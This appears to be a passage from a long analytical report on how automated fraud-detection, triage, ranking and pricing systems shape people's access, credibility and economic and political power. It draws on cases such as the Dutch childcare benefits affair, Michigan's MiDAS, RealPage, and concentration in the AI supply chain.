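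The experiment provides little evidence that people discount a ranking once they notice that it is biased. The participants who noticed a bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. However, there were only 20 of them, and the researchers identified them by asking whether anything about the content had bothered them. They may have noticed the bias because they read more carefully, and that closer reading could explain the larger change.

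Platforms can also affect credibility more directly, by labelling posts "verified" or "disputed" to show readers how far to trust them, without changing where the posts appear. Spam and authenticity scores usually affect visibility instead, because platforms use them to hide or demote posts from accounts that look fake. People can see a label on their posts and object to it, but if their posts are quietly demoted, they may think that nobody was interested.

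These scores are sometimes wrong, as a bank's fraud checks are. Suppose a platform has a million genuine accounts and 50,000 fake ones, and its filter hides 95% of the fake accounts and 1% of the genuine ones. It hides 47,500 fake accounts and 10,000 genuine ones, so about one in six hidden accounts is genuine. If Ruth's business account is one of those 10,000, she loses visibility because the platform misjudged her credibility.

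If a filter's mistakes are random, they favour no one in particular, but if it makes more mistakes about people who write in a second language, it puts that group at a disadvantage. Either way, the platform has power over speakers if it can choose whom to hide or exempt.

The field experiments provide some evidence about how platforms treat more and less credible sources. On Facebook and Instagram, people saw more content from untrustworthy sources when they stopped using the algorithm, which suggests that it had been limiting such content. On X, the algorithm showed far fewer posts from news organisations than a chronological feed did, so professional journalists reached fewer of the people who had chosen to follow them. This does not mean that X's users saw more falsehoods, because news organisations are not always more accurate than activists.

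## What do fraud detection and triage tools do to access and credibility?

A person flagged for fraud can lose access to a benefit or a bank account. They can also lose credibility, because the institution stops taking their word. When a platform wrongly treats an account as fake, its owner loses readers, but the same kind of mistake by a welfare agency may leave a family without the money it lives on.

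### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims and 1% of them are fraudulent (the base rate). The agency's model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, but also 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it flags (495 out of 585) are honest.

In general, if p is the base rate, d the share of frauds detected and f the share of honest claims flagged:

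Share of flagged people who are innocent = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

The model classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even with a low false alarm rate it flags more honest claims than fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so only a third of the people flagged would be innocent.

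The agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. The figures below are invented, like those above.

| Agency flags scores above | Frauds caught (out of 100) | Honest claims flagged (out of 9,900) | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 99 | 62% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 10 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 30 more frauds and flags 396 more honest people, or about 13 for each extra fraud.

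Even at the lowest threshold, the flags help investigators decide which claims to check. Checking the 585 flagged claims would find 90 frauds, compared with about six in 585 claims chosen at random. A second, equally accurate check would cut the share of flagged claims that are innocent from 85% to 23%, but only if its errors were independent of the model's.

How much a false alarm hurts depends on what the agency does before it checks the claim. It may stop payment and ask the claimant to prove she is entitled to the money, which is hard if she has lost a receipt or doesn't know what the agency suspects. Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, according to a report on a state audit by the news site Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of these claims were presumably fraudulent, but any honest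 claimants had to wait too.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so honest parents can end up owing money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax office, which ran the scheme, began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" in 2013. If a parent's score was high, the office suspended payments and civil servants investigated, but they could not see why the model had given that score. The office often refused to tell parents what evidence was missing.

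The model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which raised the scores of foreign parents. The software caused this harm, although people had chosen what to put in it.

Most of the financial damage came from how the office then treated families. It read the law so strictly that it could reclaim all the benefits a family had received because of one missing signature. Staff could label parents as fraudsters for even the smallest mistake. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

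The model influenced which families the office investigated, but the rules determined how much they lost. Parents with a missing signature would have faced the same demands if the office had picked them at random. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more.

The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. It affected tens of thousands of parents, but the exact number is disputed. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), sources told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more. The number of people compensated is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

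NPO Radio 1 reported in *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* that the cost of redress for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is approaching €12 billion, and that the responsible minister hopes to finish by the end of 2027. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

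### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, used fixed rules to handle unemployment claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how it could take a case from suspicion to punishment without human involvement:

1. MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire to claimants whose records did not match.
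2. If a claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was not deliberate.
3. It demanded the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
4. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it arranged to intercept tax refunds. The agency could then take part of the claimant's wages.

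Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire sent to an online account she had stopped checking. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She learned from her credit report how much she owed.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review, which covered 22,427 cases according to the Associated Press (2017).

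In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to collect too much. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. It could not judge intent, and the agency had set it to treat a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud.

The agency wrote these rules, and its vendor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. State law set the size of the penalties. The consultancy CSG had recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, though it had also urged the agency to make staff less reluctant to find fraud. The court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes Stephen Geskey, an agency official, as testifying that his advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded".

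Human review alone would probably not have solved the problem, because staff could use the same rules and the agency reversed many of the findings that staff had handled. The cases that went to them may also have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure exactly how much human involvement helped.

Officials at the agency could change how it treated every claimant by editing one rule. In Lazar's terms, that is concentrated power, but the agency already had authority over these claimants. Automation made that authority easier to use. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and links the growth to MiDAS.

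Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later promised $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024, a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Cahoo's own lawsuit was less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the appeals court held that two supervisors were immune from the claims. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly showed that this procedure was unlawful.

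### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid such failures. Its Smart Check model helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and published *The Limits of Ethical AI* in 2025. The city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros, tested the model extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients to comment on its design.

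The first tests found bias, so the city revised the model. According to a summary of the investigation by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the revised model on real applications. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city concluded the model was neither fair nor effective. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the model under *Researchworthiness* and gives September 2023 as the end of its use.

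Here the bias came from the software, and the city limited the damage by having staff investigate flagged cases instead of penalizing people automatically, and by ending the pilot when it went badly. But staff then went back to deciding whom to investigate, and they may have biases that are harder to measure.

### When a bank closes an account

Banks use software to flag signs of fraud and money laundering, such as large sums that arrive and leave on the same day. Staff may review the alert, and the bank may then freeze or close the account. The bank often gives no reason, partly because British and American law restrict what it can tell customers about reports of suspicious activity. A customer whose account is closed might therefore never learn which transfer caused the closure, and so could not explain that transfer to the bank.

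British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures that the UK's financial regulator released in 2023. The figures do not show how many closures began with an automated alert, or how many were mistakes.

When one bank suspects a customer of fraud, other banks may learn of it. British banks and other firms share records of suspected fraud through an organisation called Cifas, where the records usually stay for six years. Under its rules, members should not refuse a customer because of a record alone, but people with such records report difficulty opening accounts. In the United States, a company called ChexSystems keeps records of problem accounts for up to five years, and many banks consult them.

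A refusal by one bank can lead to refusals by others, even if they use different software. No published study seems to have followed people after a bank closed their account and counted how many other banks turned them down, so the extent of systemic rejection in banking is unknown.

### Who gets care, and who pays for it

A low score from a triage tool can lead staff to take a patient's symptoms less seriously, even if the tool, unlike a fraud model, isn't designed to detect dishonesty.

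The best-known example of bias in a health tool comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a proxy for how much care they would need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If a white patient had cost $8,000 a year and a Black patient with the same illnesses had cost $6,000, the algorithm would tend to rate the white patient as needier.

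The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the study estimated that removing its bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the vendor changed the algorithm to predict illness as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

More recent disputes concern tools that help insurers decide what to pay for. UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families say the company stopped paying when the estimated period ended, against doctors' advice, and that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

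In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the families' contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff or doctors would make these decisions. He dismissed their other claims and did not decide whether the software had wrongly denied anyone care.

Private insurers in Medicare, the American public programme mainly for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients appealed 11.7% of these denials and at least partly won 81.7% of the appeals, or about 300,000 cases. This does not mean that most denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the denials that weren't appealed were wrong equally often, there would be another 2.3 million wrong denials, but nobody knows how often they were. The figures also don't separate decisions that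 involved software from those that did not.

Since January 2026, Medicare has been running a trial called WISeR, in which technology companies in six states use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as knee surgery for arthritis, before Medicare pays. The trial is due to last six years. A clinician has to make the final decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money saved, adjusted for the quality of their work. Like the Dutch recovery target, this payment rule could encourage wrongful refusals however accurate the software is.

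### What these tools do well

A fair comparison should include decisions made without the software. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had switched off automatic fraud findings, appeal judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. Appeals are not typical cases and often include new evidence, but the figure suggests claimants could not simply rely on human staff to get decisions right.

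The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Money lost to fraud cannot go to honest claimants, and a well-chosen threshold for flagging claims could also spare many of them a needless investigation.

Triage software can also speed up care. In a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals, published in 2023, software alerted doctors to brain scans that showed signs of a major stroke. Patients received treatment to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner on average. A false alarm there takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, whereas in Michigan a family could lose its tax refund because of one.

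Software can also leave better evidence of its mistakes than people do. MiDAS marked each automatic step with the word "batch", which later helped show where a person had been involved. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with medical records for thousands of patients, and test a correction. Thousands of people's separate hunches would be much harder to reconstruct. But this advantage depends on access to the records. For years, Dutch parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not find out how the childcare model worked.

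### The same person, flagged again

Several of these cases suggest how a flag in one area could harm someone in another. In Michigan, Carr reports, people wrongly accused of fraud lost the ability to sign a lease or get a mortgage, and some still failed credit checks years later. The resulting debts could damage a person's credit record, so a landlord or lender could turn them away without seeing the fraud flag. These accounts show that such harm happened, but they don't measure how common it was.

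The most detailed evidence comes from FSV, a separate Dutch tax blacklist that held the names of about 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press in *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, NL Times reported in *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million. Much of the information on the list was wrong, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* from the EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

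The government found no harm from the list for most people on it. The responsible minister reported in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), that being on the list had affected 17,337 people. Some remained under intensive checks for too long, and others could not get a payment plan for their debts. Another 113,298 people had a tax correction or a refused request that the tax office attributed to other causes.

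The tax office also passed some of this information to outsiders. For its report *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022), the accounting firm PwC searched about 300,000 emails and found 536 disclosures, covering about 12,000 people. Most of those people appeared in four bulk emails, three of which went to consultancies that were probably working for the tax office. About 90% of all disclosures went to public bodies, such as benefit agencies and local councils. PwC warned that the true scale was much larger, because it had searched only 18 mailboxes and had strong signs that about 125 others were relevant.

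The minister's letter gives a later count of 300 disclosures about 510 people. The organisations that received the disclosures said they could find no consequences for anyone, but they were checking their own conduct, and the investigation did not cover telephone calls. A further government review, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, says other disclosures cannot be ruled out.

Researchers would need linked records from agencies, banks and insurers to find out how often unrelated systems flag the same honest people. If five systems each wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, and their errors were independent, about 2.3% of honest people would receive at least two flags and about one in 3.2 million would receive all five. The real figures could be much higher if the systems all treat an irregular income or a recent move as suspicious. No published study appears to measure this overlap across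 welfare, banking and health.

The Dutch tax office asked people listed in FSV to come forward if they thought another public body had used the information against them. In the first twelve days of June 2023, 133 people did. The office was still working out how to check their cases.

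## Who gains economic power as these systems spread?

The Dutch tax office already had authority over the families it flagged. In private markets, narrow systems might create new power or move it from one company to another. Companies that use or sell these systems could gain power, as could platforms that rank sellers and suppliers of the language models and computing that many narrow tools now run on.

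A company can gain profit, market share or control over other people's access to something, and these do not always go together. Suppose 35 of the 40 landlords in Ruth's city buy tenant scores from the same vendor. The vendor has 87.5% of the market, but may make little profit if a rival would undercut any price rise. It still has a lot of control over who can rent a flat, because it decides what goes into the score. The owner of one luxury building might make more money but have almost no influence over where people live. Claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, is mainly about control, although profit and market share can help a company gain it.

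### Companies that use the systems

High fixed costs favour large firms. Suppose a résumé filter costs $1 million to build and $1 per application to run. In the first year, an employer with a million applications would spend $2 on each, and an employer with 10,000 would spend $101 on each.

Large firms adopted AI first. Kristina McElheran and colleagues analysed a US Census Bureau survey and found that fewer than 6% of American firms used AI in 2018, but these firms employed about 18% of workers. In a 2024 paper, Tania Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested more in AI staff during the 2010s grew faster. Most of this growth was among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. This is some of the best evidence that firms that deploy AI gain market share, but it comes from a time when a firm usually had to hire specialists to use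 AI.

More recent data cover only large firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption among these companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, and that the technology sector is far ahead. Within that sector, companies with more employees and a higher stock-market value relative to their assets tend to be more advanced adopters. But successful companies can afford to experiment more, so AI may not be the reason for their success.

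Even if large firms grow, customers may not have fewer choices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, cites research finding that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. A national chain that opens a branch in a town with only one shop contributes to both trends. The paper also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since efficient firms may simply have won more customers.

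Some large firms may gain little from AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm that cannot use AI on some of its clients' work. Because AI can save money only on the rest, adopting it may not be worthwhile, however rich the firm is. Its market share can then fall, even if the market grows enough to keep its lawyers busy.

### Vendors and their data

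A vendor can spread the cost of a résumé filter over many customers. If 100 employers, each with 10,000 applications, shared the $1 million filter, they would pay $2 per application, the same as the large employer. Vendors therefore reduce the advantage of large deployers but may gain one themselves.

Data may be one source of economic power. In *Concentrated power and economic embeddings in ML & AI*, Rieder, Sileno and Gordon describe a loop in which an accurate system attracts users, their activity provides more training data, and the data make the system more accurate. This loop can turn an early lead into dominance. The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, and does not measure how strong the loop is.

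The hiring vendor pymetrics had an advantage of this kind because it trained its models partly on its own database, which a new competitor would not have had. The database would protect pymetrics from competitors only if a large database made its filters much better than a small one would. A client might also stay with a vendor because switching would mean connecting new software and retraining staff.

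### RealPage and the price of a flat

The best evidence about a vendor's effect on a market comes from RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. According to *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the complaint also alleged that RealPage used its pool of data and its contract terms to entrench its position.

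*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tests whether the software led landlords to act together, using rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas.

If the software only helped landlords follow the market, they would cut rents faster in a recession and raise them faster in a recovery. If it maximised their joint profit, they would charge more and leave more flats empty than if each acted alone.

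Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of both. Landlords with the software charged less and filled more flats than similar landlords without it during the 2008–2010 recession, then charged more and filled fewer during the 2014–2016 recovery. But landlords also charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where many others used the same product. Nearby landlords' use of a competing product made no detectable difference.

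Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore estimated demand for flats in ten cities and tested whether landlords using the same product priced for joint or separate profit. Joint profit fitted the data better. The difference between the two averaged $25 a month per flat in 2019, or about $1.3 billion a year across the 4.2 million flats whose landlords used the software, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

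Other estimates are higher, including $53 a month in slides on the same research by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that nearly one in four American multifamily rentals used a RealPage algorithm. According to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, that report put the extra cost at $70 a month per flat, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023.

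Work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol on markets with limited capacity, described in a PYMNTS article, suggests that the true effect on rents should be small. Landlords gain from acting together because a tenant who leaves one of them over a rent rise may move to another. If the other buildings are nearly full, few tenants can move, so the landlords have less to gain. Shared information can also change rents even if nobody colludes. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, tries to separate this effect from that of collusion.

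If the estimates are right, landlords gained profit but not market share, because coordination left more of their flats empty. RealPage gained market share by buying its main competitor, LRO, in December 2017. The two products previously had similar shares, and after the purchase over 95% of landlords who used pricing software were RealPage customers. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant link between this increase in concentration and rents or occupancy, perhaps because RealPage did not combine the products immediately.

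Under a settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A judge approved the settlement in 2026, WSOC-TV reports. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, according to Newsday.

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement fund covers leases between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. If the $25 estimate held for all seven years, the extra rent would be about $9 billion, and the fund would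 cover 4% of it. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether they had broken the law.

Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states are still pursuing antitrust claims. The District of Columbia's separate case also continues but no longer has a trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

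Algorithms may also raise prices when sellers don't share private data. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only where they had a competitor. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), general-purpose language models set prices in simulated markets. Gemini and Claude always started above the price a monopolist would charge, and DeepSeek nearly always did. Price cuts followed in markets with Gemini or Claude, so customers might not have kept paying the opening prices. If prices did end up higher, sellers would gain profit without anyone gaining control over the market.

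### Platforms that rank sellers

An online marketplace can profit from controlling how visible each seller is in its ranking, even if it attracts no more customers. Suppose a seller earns $10 on each sale and would lose 20 sales a month if the marketplace moved it down the page. The seller would pay the marketplace up to $200 a month for an advert that prevented the loss.

A platform that sells its own products has another reason to use its control over rankings, because it can place those products above its competitors'. This is called self-preferencing, and the European Commission found that Google had done it with its shopping service. How much a platform can gain this way depends on its performative power, which is how much it can change customers' behaviour by changing the ranking.

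In a 2023 study, Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay looked for the same practice at Amazon. They used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw, and found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies. Amazon's products might have been better in ways the researchers could not observe, but Amazon controlled the ranking and so had the means to favour them.

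In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search and search advertising, a category for companies with substantial and entrenched market power. The decision also covers AI-written answers in Google's search results. It allows the regulator to consider special rules for Google, but is not a finding that Google has broken the law.

### Suppliers of models and computing

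Many vendors of narrow tools rent a language model from another company, which may rent its computers from a third. IBM, for example, rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). A supplier like OpenAI could affect many vendors and their customers by raising its prices, withdrawing a model or changing the uses it allows.

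Cen and colleagues used a language model to find relationships between organisations in more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. To measure concentration, they counted ties between companies, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. They treated a company's share of all ties as its market share, and used two standard measures:

- The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 if they are all equal and close to 1 if one of many companies has everything.
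- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 if many companies have small shares.

If n companies have shares s_1 to s_n, which add up to 1:

Gini = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n)

HHI = Σ_i s_i²

For two companies with shares of 75% and 25%, the Gini is 0.25 and the HHI is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, here 1.6.

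The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same market, as these invented examples show.

| Market | Gini | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies with 50% each | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ten companies with 9% each, and 90 that share the other 10% equally | 0.8 | 0.081 | 12.3 |

A market with two equal companies has a Gini coefficient of 0, although customers have only two choices. Adding 90 tiny companies to a market with ten large ones raises the Gini, but customers can still choose between the ten large companies.

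The AI supply chain looks more like the second market.

| Type of tie | Companies | Gini | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38.2 |

The study calculates the HHI for computing and hardware from ties, not sales. A chipmaker with three customers who each spend $10 billion has three ties, while a software company with thirty small customers has thirty. This makes it misleading to compare the study's figure with the 2023 American merger guidelines, which call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. On the scale regulators often use, which multiplies the HHI by 10,000, the study's figure would be about 540. Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would probably show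 more concentration.

A count of ties can also miss how much others depend on a company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, has 158 recorded supply ties, while US federal agencies, which are mostly customers, have 330. TSMC comes first when the study ranks organisations by how far up the supply chain they are.

The researchers started by searching for 36 model developers by name, so these companies have many recorded ties, while smaller companies may have only one or two. This method probably raises the Gini coefficient and may lower the HHI by spreading ties among the 36.

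Whether concentration has increased over time depends on the measure. Cen and colleagues conclude that it has, and the Gini coefficient did rise overall. But 1/HHI also rose, which means the HHI fell. Both can happen if many small companies join the network while ties spread more evenly among the large ones.

Skilled staff may be another source of advantage. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that leading firms receive a growing share of the AI specialists who change employers. Together with the map, this shows that a few companies are central to the industry, but not how much profit they make or how often they use their position to control what others can do.

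### Cheap models and easy switching

AI can also help small companies compete. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites a 2024 study of computer vision that found most possible uses would not be worthwhile if each firm had to build its own model. Firms can now rent one, so Ruth could pay a monthly fee for software that reads her clients' receipts. Once, only a large accountancy firm might have been able to build such software. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that innovation has historically lowered barriers to entry as well as creating economies of scale.

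Suppliers of language models also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a vendor pays $100,000 a year for a closed model, which it can use only through the supplier. An equally good open model would cost $40,000 a year to run and $30,000 to switch to. To keep this customer for the next year, the closed supplier can charge at most $70,000. As *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, open models can therefore hold down prices even if nobody switches. A supplier with a high market share may then have little power over price.

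Many customers pay more for closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching between models is fairly easy. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text) processed there. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. Customers may have thought the better performance was worth the price, or the cost of switching may have deterred them. However, a start-up called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

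Whether cheap models become good enough depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a fixed budget with models whose developers spend exponentially more each year. Both improve as hardware and methods get better. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, such as 100% accuracy, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. Without an upper limit, the gap may persist or grow.

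Suppose a cheap fraud filter makes mistakes on 10% of payments and an expensive one on 5%. A few years later, the rates are 1% and 0.2%. The gap has fallen from 5 percentage points to 0.8, but the cheap filter now makes five times as many mistakes as the expensive one, up from twice as many. A small shop might not notice the difference. A bank that checks 10 million payments would make 100,000 mistakes with the cheap filter and 20,000 with the expensive one, so it might still pay for the better one. In many narrow tasks, as in fraud filtering, accuracy can't rise above 100%, which should help small vendors catch up for customers who don't need near-perfect accuracy.

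Open weights also reduce a supplier's control, because the supplier cannot withdraw or alter a model once a vendor has downloaded it. The vendor still needs computers to run the model. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, warn that open models may not spread power widely if the best closed models stay ahead or if making money from open ones requires a lot of capital. If twenty hiring vendors download the same open model, they may still reject the same applicants, though the model's developer could no longer change which applicants are rejected.

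Competition between vendors mainly protects the customers who buy their systems. A landlord who dislikes one tenant-screening score can buy another, but tenants cannot choose which score the landlord uses. Competition might even hurt tenants, since landlords have reason to prefer the pricing software that brings in the most rent.

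## How could this turn into political power, and how far could it go?

Political power here means influence over how a society makes and enforces its rules, and over who holds office. For example, tenants who cannot choose which score a landlord uses can still ask their city council to ban it. The company that sells the score gains political power if it can stop the council from acting, and a government agency gains it if it can decide whom the rules apply to.

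Limited tools could add to that kind of power in several ways. The evidence is best for surveillance, and much thinner for the others.

### Sorting people into categories

A government cannot tax people or pay them benefits until it can identify them and sort them into categories. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) treats the ability to classify people as a form of power. Bureaucracies exercised this power with filing cabinets, and now companies and governments also use algorithms.

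Farrell and Fourcade argue that people can fight a category only if they know about it. Their example is American lending. Until the 1970s, many lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, a pattern anyone could see on a map. After the law banned open discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores. Racial gaps remained, but they were harder to see and harder to organise against. Some lenders now use even weaker signals, such as how charged a person usually keeps their phone.

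A landlord who put up a sign refusing anyone with an old rent dispute might soon face a protest. When a tenant score shuts out the same people, Ruth and the others may never learn that they were all refused for the same reason.

### Joining databases

If a government could read and act on the records of all five organisations Ruth dealt with, it would have power over much more of her life than any one of them had, even though none of the five systems had changed.

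The US government took steps in this direction in 2025. In March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. In April, the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to help immigration officials find people's addresses. The officials requested addresses for roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS gave them about 47,000 in August. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, ruling that the IRS had probably broken the law.

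Another project affected voters. The Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE, its tool for checking immigration status, to Social Security records so that states could search their voter lists for noncitizens. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Counties then wrote to these people, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. In Travis County, about a quarter of the 97 people on the list had given the state proof of citizenship when they registered. As with Michigan's fraud questionnaires, people who missed the letter could be penalized for not replying.

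The Texas list covered only 0.015% of the state's voters, too few to change the result of most elections. The list is still relevant to claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, because whoever chooses the records and the deadline has some influence over who can vote. It does not show that anyone used that influence to help a party.

*How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence* (Krupiy, 2024) goes further, arguing that everyday AI products amplify one another's effects and that corporate and state power are now so entangled that it no longer makes sense to separate them. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and its conclusion seems too strong. In the IRS case, it was clear which agency had asked for the addresses and which had supplied them, so a judge could order the right one to stop.

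### Choosing whom to pursue

Joined records also make it easier to enforce the law selectively. Suppose a country has 50 minor rules about taxes, permits and benefits, and each person has an independent 5% chance of breaking any one of them in a given year. About 92% of people will break at least one (1 − 0.95^50). If officials can search all the records, they can find a real offence by almost anyone they dislike. Each prosecution might look fair on its own, and the abuse would show only if the people prosecuted were compared with the offenders who were not.

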